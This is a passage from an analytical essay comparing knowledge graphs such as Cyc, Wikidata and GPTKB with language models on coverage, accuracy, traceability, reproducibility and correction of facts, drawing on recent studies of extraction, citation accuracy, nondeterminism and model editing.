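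Marcus is kinder to Cyc in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*. He considers it neither a success nor a failure, and notes that the company was still in business after 40 years. He was Lenat's co-author and friend, so his opinion is not neutral. Cyc also had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc found a possible case of insider dealing from an organisational chart. Two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who do so know each other. A table of trades would not contain this kind of common sense, but this is only one example, and it comes from the company.

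Cyc's builders wrote down a great many statements that triples cannot hold, so richer logic does extend what can be recorded. It is less clear that software can make good use of such statements, and the strongest evidence is Lenat's account of Cyc's general theorem prover, the only part meant to handle anything its language can express. The prover was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. Around 2013 the team quietly switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

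Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialised programs to answer questions. One of them handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way by storing every chain of "located in" links in advance and looking up the result. A graph database can do much the same. Cyc became fast enough to use largely by returning to narrow kinds of question that have efficient methods, and graphs also gain speed by limiting the kinds of question they handle.

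Firmer conclusions about Cyc are hard to draw because few outsiders could test it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed nature may explain its lukewarm reception elsewhere. Lenat wrote in 1995 that experience would settle whether applications need something like Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* reports that 30 years later researchers still had no conclusive answer.

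The case for writing down everyday common sense as explicit rules has weakened since 2023. Lenat and Marcus complained that ChatGPT reported Romeo's suicide but could not tell them whether he dies in the play. Current models easily answer questions like that without a written rule linking suicide to death. Explicit rules are still useful where someone needs to inspect the reasoning.

Hogan and colleagues would give graphs the harder factual questions, and search engines and language models most requests for explanations, plans and advice. Wikidata, for instance, lists many national dishes and their ingredients but not how to cook them. This division fits the evidence better than either of the other views, though a single question often needs both kinds of system. For the rugby final, a graph could supply the score, the cards and the kicks, all exact and checkable. A writer or a language model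 would then have to argue which of them mattered, and the reader could at least check the argument against the facts.

### Does cheap extraction change the limit?

Cyc's assertions were expensive because experts wrote them by hand, and a language model can now do much of the writing. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, using an ontology of about 9,000 concepts that took three decades to build. They gave Claude 4.5 a short text on replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. The text contained six words the system did not have, two familiar words in new senses, and the compound "power panel".

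The model matched "holder" to the existing concept of a container, based on words with similar uses such as "socket" and "bracket", and added that a holder is for holding things. "Power panel" fitted no existing concept, so the model created one. The model produced nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, all of which passed an automatic check against the ontology's rules.

That check can miss errors in meaning. The model linked "fuse" to the existing concept CIRCUIT-BREAKER, and the new concept for the panel lists a circuit breaker and a door as its parts. The text was about replacing a blown fuse, whereas a circuit breaker can be reset. The entry for "fuse" has extra constraints that may record this difference, but the panel's entry does not record it. The panel's entry still passed because the rules require a part to be a physical object, and a circuit breaker is one. The researchers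 did not measure accuracy or savings on a larger scale, so the experiment shows only that the method can work.

The saving could still be large. If a model wrote 30 million assertions without human labor and a person spent one minute checking each, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, an eighth of what Cyc took. Less checking would take less time, but more mistakes like the one about the fuse would get through.

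Extraction by language models helps most with the tests that depend on labour. A model can propose an identifier for every card and kick in every rugby match, convert units and fill in dates. GPTKB uses a small model, GPT-5-mini, to decide which of several people a name in a triple refers to. Many facts that pass all five tests are missing from graphs only because nobody had time to add them, which models now make feasible.

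The other two tests depend on agreement between people. A model can extract the reasons a hundred articles give for New Zealand's defeat, each with its source, and a graph could store them as claims. This would be a good record of what commentators thought, but a query that counted the claims would return the most popular explanation, which may not be the right one. A model also can't supply a document that settles who owns the Falkland Islands, because no such document exists.

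## How complete, correct and current are knowledge graphs themselves?

Wikidata had more than 123 million entries in October 2026, but its coverage is very uneven. About a third of the entries describe scholarly articles, as Bluerasberry notes. More than 313 million statements use the relation "cites work", which links an article to one it cites. That is nearly a fifth of the 1.6 billion statements Wikidata held at the start of 2025, though the total has probably grown since.

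Size also depends on what one counts. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) gives 8.08 billion triples for a version of Wikidata with only the short-form statements, about half the number in the full graph. Google reported 500 billion facts in its graph in 2020, about 300 times the number of statements in Wikidata, but outsiders can't check how many are right.

### Coverage by region, and references

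Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, compared how detailed Wikidata's entries are for different countries. They scored each entry on six features, including its references, its qualifiers, the number of other entries that link to it and the languages in which it has a name. A clustering program grouped entries with similar scores. Of the 852 oil paintings from Brazil, 48% fell into the least detailed group, compared with none of the 901 from France.

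The results for writers show a similar gap.

| Writers | Entries | In the poorest group | In the richest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian women | 426 | 66% | 1% |
| Nigerian men | 1,396 | 80% | 1% |
| UK women | 4,649 | about a third | 15% |
| UK men | 7,996 | about a third | 24% |

Wikidata has seven times as many UK writers as Nigerian ones, although Nigeria has more than three times the population. The reason is unclear from the scores. Editors may have neglected Nigerian writers, there may be few published sources about them, or Wikidata's relations may be poorly suited to describing them. Brazilian paintings tended to have names in more languages than French ones, so the gap doesn't always favour the richer country.

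About 68% of Wikidata's statements had at least one reference in 2021, according to *Reference Statistics in Wikidata Topical Subsets*, and a later count found more than 73%. Some of the rest don't need one, because Wikidata's policy exempts common knowledge, statements that point to an external source, and statements about an item that serves as a source. But some references are weak. Many only record that the data came from a Wikipedia edition, and Nwachukwu and colleagues left these out of their scores because they don't meet Wikidata's policy.

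### Estimating what is missing

Nobody has a list of everything Wikidata ought to contain, so researchers have to estimate how complete it is. For some subjects they can compare it with an official list, such as the ACM's list of its Fellows. In other cases an editor has recorded the total. If a person's entry gives the number of children as four but names only two, half are missing.

Without a list or a total, one can compare an entry with similar ones. A tool called Recoin finds the five relations that are most common among similar entries but missing from the entry in question. It then calculates

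$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4 + f_5}{5},$$

where each f is the share of similar entries that have the missing relation. Suppose a politician's entry has no birthplace, party, education, spouse or native language, and that 90%, 70%, 50%, 25% and 15% of other politicians' entries have these. The average is 50%, so the entry scores 50%.

Recoin is good at finding an entry with less information than similar entries, but if a whole group of entries is sparse, each one looks complete compared with the others. It also checks only whether a relation is present, so it treats a scientist's entry that lists one of ten awards the same as one that lists all ten.

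A second, independent list gives an estimate for a whole set. Suppose one directory of a city's bakeries has 80 names and another has 50, with 40 names in both. The first directory contains 40 of the second one's 50 bakeries, or 80%. If the second directory is a fair sample, the first probably has about 80% of all the bakeries, so the city has about

$$\frac{80 \times 50}{40} = 100.$$

This fails if the two lists share sources. Both directories might have copied the same well-known names and missed the same back-street shops, which would make the first look more complete than it is.

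### An audit of obscure facts

The most detailed recent check of Wikidata's obscure entries was a by-product of research on language models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty to estimate how many facts a model has stored, and took 557 of them from Wikidata. After a first round of testing, Li audited the Wikidata questions. (The paper places all 557 at the three hardest levels, but its own breakdown puts only 341 there.) Li found three kinds of problem:

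- Wikidata was wrong or out of date. It gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia had 2017. It still placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019.
- Wikidata was right, but the question was ambiguous. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or to one of several counties.
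- The answer was politically disputed. Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, but China and the Philippines claim it too.

The appendix adds that some questions had several right answers, such as one about the founder of an organisation that had three. Others went wrong because of Li's own software, which, for example, took 1905 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum when Wikidata correctly had 1947.

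Ambiguity was the most common problem. Of the 119 changes Li made, 64 added a detail to the question, such as a country, 51 replaced the question, and only four corrected the answer.

Li also checked about 120 facts of different types against Wikipedia and other sources on the web. The table shows what share passed.

| Type of fact | Passed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | – |
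| Founding year | about 95% | Mostly Li's own software |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Disputed territory |
| Director of a film | 67–100% | Films with the same title |
| Founder | 75% | An organisation in place of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | The foundry in place of the sculptor |
| Creator of a painting | about 70% | Many paintings with the same title |
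| Screenwriter | 50% | Author of the story in place of the screenwriter |
| Headquarters | 25% | Out of date |
| What something is named after | mixed | Circular entries |

Wikidata does best on facts that rarely change and have only one reading, and worse where editors can interpret a relation differently. For example, it credited Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* to Susse Frères, the foundry that cast it. The foundry did make the object, in a sense, so the error looks more like confusion about the word "creator" than ignorance of who Giacometti was.

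The percentages are imprecise. If Li spread 120 checks evenly over the ten types, each rate comes from about 12 facts. Three passes out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 57%.

There is also a serious selection effect, because Li did the checks at the hardest levels, where wrong Wikidata entries collect. Li assigned the levels by putting the questions to six models of increasing size, and a question reached the hardest level if none of them gave Wikidata's answer. If Wikidata is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is counted as failing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entries are wrong and the best model correctly answers 70% of the questions based on the other 950. It fails 285 of those questions and probably all 50 based on wrong entries, so wrong entries would make up about 15% of the failed questions, three times their share of the whole set.

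This happened in Li's test, where every question whose answer Li corrected moved from the hardest level to an easier one, because models that had seemed wrong were right. The table is therefore more useful for comparing types of fact than for estimating how much of Wikidata is wrong.

### Delay, and who pays for upkeep

How often a changing fact is out of date depends on two things: the average time between changes, T, and the delay before somebody updates the graph, D. If changes come at random,

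$$\text{share out of date} = 1 - e^{-D/T},$$

which is close to D/T when the delay is short. If companies move their headquarters every 20 years on average (an assumption) and editors take two years to notice, about 10% of the entries will be out of date. For a mayor who changes every four years, a delay of two weeks gives about 1%.

The formula is another reason to doubt that 75% of the headquarters listed in Wikidata are wrong. Even if every entry dated from Wikidata's launch in 2012 and nobody had updated any since, only about half would be out of date by now.

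A live data feed can keep a share price current, which no human editor could do, but someone has to pay for the data and repair the connection when the supplier changes its format. The feed also copies the supplier's mistakes as quickly as its corrections. Feeds suit prices, scores and weather readings much better than facts that emerge from scattered news reports.

A company can pay staff to maintain its own graph, while Wikidata relies mostly on volunteers. Wikidata has about 43,000 active accounts, or one for every 2,800 entries, so people can't regularly check every entry. Programs have imported much of the data in bulk from other databases. An import is quick, but it copies the source as it was that day, so the data goes out of date unless somebody runs the import again.

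Wikidata's funding comes largely from donations. Its host, the Wikimedia Foundation, also hosts Wikipedia, which carries no advertising and depends on public donations and mostly volunteer editors (Pew Research Center, 2026). Wikidata began with €1.3 million from the Allen Institute for AI, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and Google. Anyone may use its data for free, and Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have both drawn on it, so some of the benefit goes to companies that could easily afford to maintain their own graph.

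Infrastructure, as well as labour, may limit what Wikidata covers. Universities have been willing to add their own data, and 50 of them joined one cataloguing project. But according to Bluerasberry, Wikidata has turned away new partners and large uploads since 2015 because its infrastructure couldn't handle them. A reader replied that the Wikimedia Foundation had at least $300 million in assets and endowment and should have spent some of it before the problem became a crisis. If both are right, some of Wikidata's gaps come from decisions about infrastructure spending, and more volunteers wouldn't have filled them.

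### Writing out a model's memory as a graph

Language models offer a much cheaper way to fill a graph. GPTKB 2.0, released in August 2026, tests how far this can go by building one entirely from what a model has learned, without looking anything up. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes the method:

1. GPT-5.1 lists facts about one thing as triples. The first was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer.
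2. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the object of each triple is a named thing or just a value, such as a date or a postcode.
3. For each named thing, a program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini decides whether the thing is one of these.
4. If it seems to be new, GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description. GPT-5-mini uses this to compare the thing with entries that have exactly the same name.
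5. If it is still new, it gets its own identifier and goes through the same steps.

The starting point hardly matters, because Bush leads to the United States or the Second World War in one step, and from there to almost everything else.

After 70 days, GPTKB had 38.4 million triples and 1.6 million entities. The calls to the models cost $6,992, or one dollar for every 5,500 triples. Cyc's hand-written assertions cost several dollars each, but they included general rules, which are much harder to write. The GPTKB figure also excludes the researchers' time. The graph is unfinished, because GPT-5.1 had listed facts about only around a million of the entities when the run ended.

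One of the researchers checked 200 random triples against the web and judged 94.5% true, 2% false and the rest in between. A second researcher checked 100 of the same triples and judged 90% true. If 2% is typical, GPTKB 2.0 contains very roughly 770,000 false triples. One false triple lists unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, a book about how wages are set.

Some errors come from linking a true fact to the wrong entity. For example, the model listed Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on her son Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a sixteenth-century duke, but the program linked her name to another Eleonora Gonzaga, who became Holy Roman Empress a century later. Such mistakes were fairly rare. The program was right in 91 of 100 sampled cases when it matched a new name to an existing entry with a different name, and in 98 when the names were identical.

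High accuracy for single triples doesn't guarantee a correct count. A query for members of the eurozone returns 30 results, but the eurozone has 21 members. The researchers attribute this mainly to separate entries for countries and their governments.

GPTKB 2.0 is also awkward to query because it has 207,633 relations, about 16 times as many as Wikidata. Some are as narrow as `distanceToDresden`, and a person or model querying distances between cities would have to guess that such relations exist.

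### How much better is it than the previous version?

The earlier version, which Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, describe, was larger but apparently much less accurate.

| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| How it tells things apart | By name | By identifier and description |
| Triples | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
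| Cost of model calls | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Time | 18 days | 70 days |
| Judged true by people | 75% of 100 | 94.5% of 200 |
| Judged true by software | 75.5% of 1,000 | 92.8% of 1,000 |

Some of the improvement is real, because identifiers and descriptions remove much of the ambiguity in version 1.5. That version treats the city of Munich and the film *Munich* as one thing, so a reader can't tell which of them a triple is about. Some triples were so unclear that nobody could judge them.

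But the descriptions also make the new version's triples more likely to be rated true. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the software judging the triples was not given the subject's description, the share it rated true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%. The description may have helped identify which Munich was meant. It may also have biased the verdict, since GPT-5.1 wrote both the description and the triple. Version 1.5 had no descriptions, so 80.0% is the fairer figure to compare with its 75.5%.

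Measured accuracy also depends on the judge. A simpler judge that used fixed web searches rated 19.9% of GPTKB 2.0's triples false, almost the same as the 19.5% reported for v1.5. And v1.5 covers nearly four times as many entities, so it probably includes more obscure ones, which models are more likely to get wrong. A newer model and a better method together seem to have made the graph more accurate, but probably by much less than the 19 points between 75.5% and 94.5%.

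### Are curated graphs still more accurate?

In a random sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. The researchers verified that 90.5% of the missing entities exist and found no evidence for 4.6%. The two-list method then gives a rough estimate of Wikidata's coverage. The sample has 632 entities that are in Wikidata and about 333 that are real but missing from it. If all 632 are real, Wikidata covers 632 of the 965 real entities in the sample, or about 65%.

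That figure applies only to the kinds of entities GPT-5.1 lists. It is probably too high for the world in general, because the model will have learned much of what it lists from Wikipedia, which Wikidata also covers well. But some of the missing entities may not belong in Wikidata. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 separate entities called "Faculty of Law", and Wikidata's editors may see little point in listing every university's departments.

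Facts extracted from a model's memory are also unlikely to fill the regional gaps. When the researchers queried GPTKB 2.0, they found about 86,000 results for the United States and 1,000 for China, and twice as many men as women. Copying GPTKB 2.0 into Wikidata would add a lot of American detail but much less about Nigerian writers.

GPTKB's 94.5% can't be fairly compared with the 25% or 50% in Li's table because the samples are too different. GPTKB's triples were a random sample, while Li checked obscure facts that models had failed to answer. Neither study gave random triples from both graphs to the same judge. Curated graphs may well be more accurate than the model's memory, but these studies neither confirm nor refute that.

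Whether Wikidata or a model is more reliable probably depends on the type of fact. Founding years are among Wikidata's most reliable entries, but models often guess them, since any plausible year will fit the sentence. The share of wrong answers reached 37–47% on Li's founding-year questions, compared with less than 1% on capitals, though many of the 201 models were small or old. For headquarters, a recent model may be more accurate than a Wikidata entry that nobody has edited for years. GPTKB 2.0 would soon lose that advantage, because it is fixed at the date of the model's training. It also has no references, whereas most Wikidata statements have at least one.

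If people copy model output into curated graphs, they will copy the models' errors too. These would be hard to spot among millions of correct triples, and a query would return them in the same form as facts an editor had checked. Errors could also spread because GPTKB 2.0 is on the open web, where a later model might train on it or a search-assisted model might retrieve one of its pages as a source. An invented fact could then seem to have two independent sources even though both came from GPT-5.1.

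Checking one model's triples with another helps only if the two make different mistakes. Li looked at rare facts that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. For models from different companies, the typical rate was zero. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o and several other models in 36–50% of such cases. Li thinks this may be because ERNIE trained on other models' output. Agreement between models like these is weak evidence that a triple is true.

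A language model can help check the statements in a knowledge graph without supplying any facts from memory. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) starts with a query for Wikidata statements that lack a required reference, such as the statement that Václav Havel received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. A web search finds relevant documents, and the model judges whether they support the statement. The model can still misread a document, but an editor can check the document before adding it as a reference.

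## Can an answer be traced, repeated and corrected?

A knowledge graph and a language model can both answer "Manuel Blum" when asked which Turing Award winners were born in Latin America. But they differ a good deal in where the answer came from, whether the system would give it again, and how it can be corrected if it is wrong.

### Where did the answer come from?

The graph's answer depends on four statements: one for Blum's award, one for his birthplace, and two that link Caracas to Latin America. Anyone with the query can list them. On Wikidata, a longer query also fetches their references. For the birthplace, it would look like this, with `:Blum` standing in for his code:

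```
SELECT ?place ?url WHERE {
  :Blum p:P19 ?statement .
  ?statement ps:P19 ?place .
  OPTIONAL {
    ?statement prov:wasDerivedFrom ?reference .
    ?reference pr:P854 ?url .
  }
}
```

The two patterns inside OPTIONAL link the statement to its reference and the reference to a web address. If 73% of statements have a reference and the missing ones are randomly distributed, all four statements will have references only 28% of the time (0.73⁴). Many of the missing references are harmless, since few people need a source for facts such as Caracas being in Venezuela.

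This trail shows which statements produced the answer, but not whether the references support them. The query engine never opens the cited web pages, so it returns a reference even if the link is dead or the page gives a different birthplace. If a query returns nothing, there are no matched statements to trace, only the query itself.

A closed-book answer comes with no record of where it came from. Hogan and colleagues describe language models as largely opaque because it is hard to tell which sources contributed to a reply. A user can ask the model to explain its answer, but the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, and the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. For example, "Blum was born in Caracas, which is in Venezuela" is a good argument even if the model's calculation did not involve Caracas.

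Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's explanations can be misleading. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) changed facts in a small reasoning model by altering its parameters. The edited model could start its answer with the new fact, but its written reasoning often went back to the old one. Sometimes it produced a plausible but invented explanation that kept the text coherent. These are individual cases from edited models, so they don't show how often an ordinary model's explanations are wrong.

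Search-assisted answers usually come with links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows four of the models, all of which now have successors.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
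|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An answer's links nearly always look right when opened, but readers who check them for the specific claim often won't find it.

The last column is probably too pessimistic. A language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The researchers' software also assigned each link to all the unlinked sentences before it in the same passage, some of which the link may not have been meant to support. An unsupported claim can still be true.

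Other tests give very different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40–68% of citations were accurate for three AI search engines. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. No single figure is therefore a reliable guide, but none of the tests found that readers could skip checking the cited page.

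More searching may make citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Claude's percentages appear to come from only a few dozen citations at each setting, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the drop is a problem for anyone who needs a complete list, because more searching also made agents' lists more complete.

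### Would the same question get the same answer?

A model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token i a score of ℓᵢ, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

If "Caracas" scores 2 points more than "Maracaibo" and no other token has a realistic chance, the model picks Caracas 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

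Even at temperature zero, a language model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Horace He and collaborators at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins.

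The effect on each token is small. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19%) changed, and none changed when they ran the text alone a second time. All 62 were near-ties between the top two tokens. But one changed token can alter everything after it, and at that rate a 300-token answer would have a 43% chance of changing somewhere. In a separate test on school maths problems, 54% of the outputs differed in at least one token.

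Most such differences are only in wording. A one-word answer like "Caracas" can change only if another city has almost the same score, which is most likely when the model has barely learned the fact.

Operators can prevent the problem if they accept slower answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that fixes the order of additions. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced 18 different outputs, compared with one in the deterministic mode. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

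Repeating an answer exactly also requires the same model, which a company may replace at any time. Knowledge graphs change too, and Wikidata does so constantly. To repeat an old result, a user needs a dated copy of the graph's data, just as a user of a language model needs a saved copy of its parameters.

### Does rewording the question change the answer?

Two graph queries that look different can be provably equivalent, but no such proof exists for two questions to a model. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four tests and put them to 13 models at the least random setting. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's outcome changed between right, wrong and not attempted depending on the wording for 30% of the questions. Its accuracy was still similar, at 38.3% with the original wording and an average of 37.4% across all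 wordings, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

This may also explain why rewording had no significant effect in the WikiProfile test described earlier, which compared average scores. The true variation is probably larger than 30%, because two different wrong answers counted as the same outcome. However, a few rewordings may have changed the meaning, and batching may have caused some of the differences. GPT-4.1 was the newest OpenAI model in the study. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, so current models probably do better.

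### Extracting a model's knowledge twice

Variation matters more when a model produces thousands of facts, as in the GPTKB graphs. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether repeated builds of such a graph give the same result. For each of three topics, they built a graph ten times with GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, starting from one entity, such as the Babylonian king Hammurabi, and stopping when nothing new on the topic came up.

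The size of the graphs was fairly stable, but the contents were not. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of entries two lists share by the number of different entries in both lists together. For two lists of n entries that share s of them,

$$J = \frac{s}{2n - s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s}{n} = \frac{2J}{1 + J}.$$

The "share in common" column below comes from this formula. A close match means that an entity in the other run had a very similar name.

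| Topic | Average number of entities | Jaccard score | Share in common | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 50% | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | 58% | 61% |
| Companies in Germany's DAX index | 274 | 0.51 | 68% | 69% |

Giordano and Razniewski read the score of 0.33 as meaning that about a third of the elements match exactly, but for lists of similar length it means about half. This changes the interpretation. They conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed". But allowing for different names raises the match by only 1 to 9 points, so most of the entities missing from a second run seem to be really missing and not just renamed. (Their test for a close match was strict and may have overlooked some renamed entities.)

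Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the overlap between runs, which suggests that sampling is not the main problem. The method probably magnifies small differences, because a run that misses a king, for example, also misses every temple and battle it would have reached only through that king. Obscure entities were less likely to reappear than popular ones.

Keeping only the entities found in all three runs raised the rate of close matches for Babylon from 58% to 75%, but left just 564 to 689 entities. The researchers did not check how many of the facts were true. A query on a finished GPTKB graph returns the same answer every time, but rebuilding the graph would probably change some of the answers.

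Research agents can vary even more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity task ten times. Two reports typically had a Jaccard score of 0.12 for the entities they named and just over 0.01 for their links. With about 79 links per report, that means only one or two links in common. The study tested one system on one open-ended task, which many different reports could have answered well. A question with a single answer should give more consistent results, though perhaps from different sources each time.

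### Repeatable and wrong

Getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is right. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold. The models gave almost identical lists each time, but some of the lists had no genes in common with those from a standard statistical program.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from those that recur whatever the wording. Rewording the question can reveal only the first type. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that automatic hallucination detectors have the same weakness because they mainly detect inconsistency. A graph also repeats an error in its data until somebody corrects it.

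### How do you correct a wrong answer?

If Wikidata wrongly gave Blum's birthplace as Maracaibo, an editor could change that one statement to Caracas. Every later query on the updated data would then use Caracas, including one that counts laureates by city of birth. Copies of the graph may stay out of date for a while, and a later bulk import could bring the error back.

The most thorough way to correct a model is to find the misleading texts in its training data, fix them and train it again. Hogan and colleagues note that even this might not work, because the wrong answer may combine pieces of several texts. Retraining is also far too expensive to do just to correct one person's birthplace.

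Researchers have therefore tried to edit the parameters directly. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT locate the parameters that seem most closely connected with a fact and adjust them to make the new answer the most likely one. Reported success rates in early tests were about 96%, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured 38.5% when the edited models answered normally.

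One test question asks who the photographer Grete Stern married, and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola. In the usual tests, the software gave the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicted each new one, so a model that would have started with the wrong name still got credit for the rest. The software also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors. Without this help, and after 1,000 consecutive edits, the average success rate was about 10%.

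A simpler method is to add the correction to the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of right answers after a long series of corrections. Follow-on questions require the model to use the new fact, for example by reversing it.

| Method | Same question | Reworded question | Follow-on question |
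|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (edits parameters) | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit (edits parameters) | 46% | 35% | 8% |
| SCR (adds the correction to the prompt) | 90% | 90% | 45% |

SCR did much better, but it makes each answer slower because the software has to find the relevant correction and the model has to process a longer prompt. It also works only when the software supplies the right correction. Even with SCR, the model failed more than half of the follow-on questions. A graph avoids these failures because every query reads the same corrected statement.

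### What else does editing change?

Editing can also damage abilities unrelated to the corrected facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026), a model with 7 billion parameters received 1,000 edits. With one cautious editing method, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, did not change, but the model became worse at deciding which documents to believe.

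To measure this, Anand asked about facts that the edits had not changed, and gave the model a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 47% with the cautious method and 45% with MEMIT. This was a stress test, since ordinary searches rarely return such a bad mixture, but the result is worrying for search-assisted answers, which depend on judging conflicting pages.

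Three of the five combinations of model and editing method that Anand tested dropped to the level of random guessing on MMLU. The usual checks for editing did not detect this, because the models still gave the edited facts correctly every time and their answers to unrelated questions looked normal.

Newer methods seem to cause less damage. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports steady scores on six general tests, and only a slight loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text between 200 and 1,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method largely preserves general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. But good general scores would not rule out the damage Anand found.

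The studies by Anand, Ren and Yang all used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models might tolerate editing better. Customers of the leading commercial models usually can't edit the parameters, so supplying the correction in the prompt is the practical choice for them, and the evidence so far suggests it is also the better one.

### When do these properties decide the choice?

Being able to trace and repeat an answer matters far more in audited reporting than in planning a holiday. An auditor may ask in March how a company arrived at a figure in its December report. The company can rerun the saved query on a dated copy of its records and show which entries make up the total. A relational database can do this just as well as a graph. A research agent that finds mostly new sources each time would be a poor substitute, even if its figure were right.

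Answers from medical records must be traceable, repeatable and correctable. If a record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a doctor must be able to find out who entered it, and the correction must reach everyone who later treats the patient.

Ganesh and colleagues tested models on a medical test question about a 24-year-old woman, 28 weeks pregnant, with fever, joint pain and suspected Lyme disease. They asked it several times, shuffling the order of the possible answers. Llama3-8B kept changing its choice, which would at least have warned a doctor not to rely on it. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, chose tetracycline every time, so repeating the question would only have made the wrong answer look more reliable. Tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy, and the safer amoxicillin was among the options.

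This was an exam question put to a small, old model, and a current model would probably answer it correctly. A graph could not have diagnosed the woman from the description either. But if the graph recorded that tetracycline is risky in pregnancy, a program could check every prescription against that record, whether a doctor or a model had suggested the drug. A pharmacist could look up the source of the warning, and an editor could update the warning for everyone if the medical advice changed.

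## Does giving a language model graph facts keep the strengths of both?

A language model with access to a graph usually makes fewer false statements than the same model relying on its memory, but the combined system rarely keeps the guarantees of exact lookup. A query engine has to return every match in the stored data. In a combined system, a language model usually decides what to look up, writes the final answer, or does both, and it can make mistakes at either step.

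### Three ways to combine them

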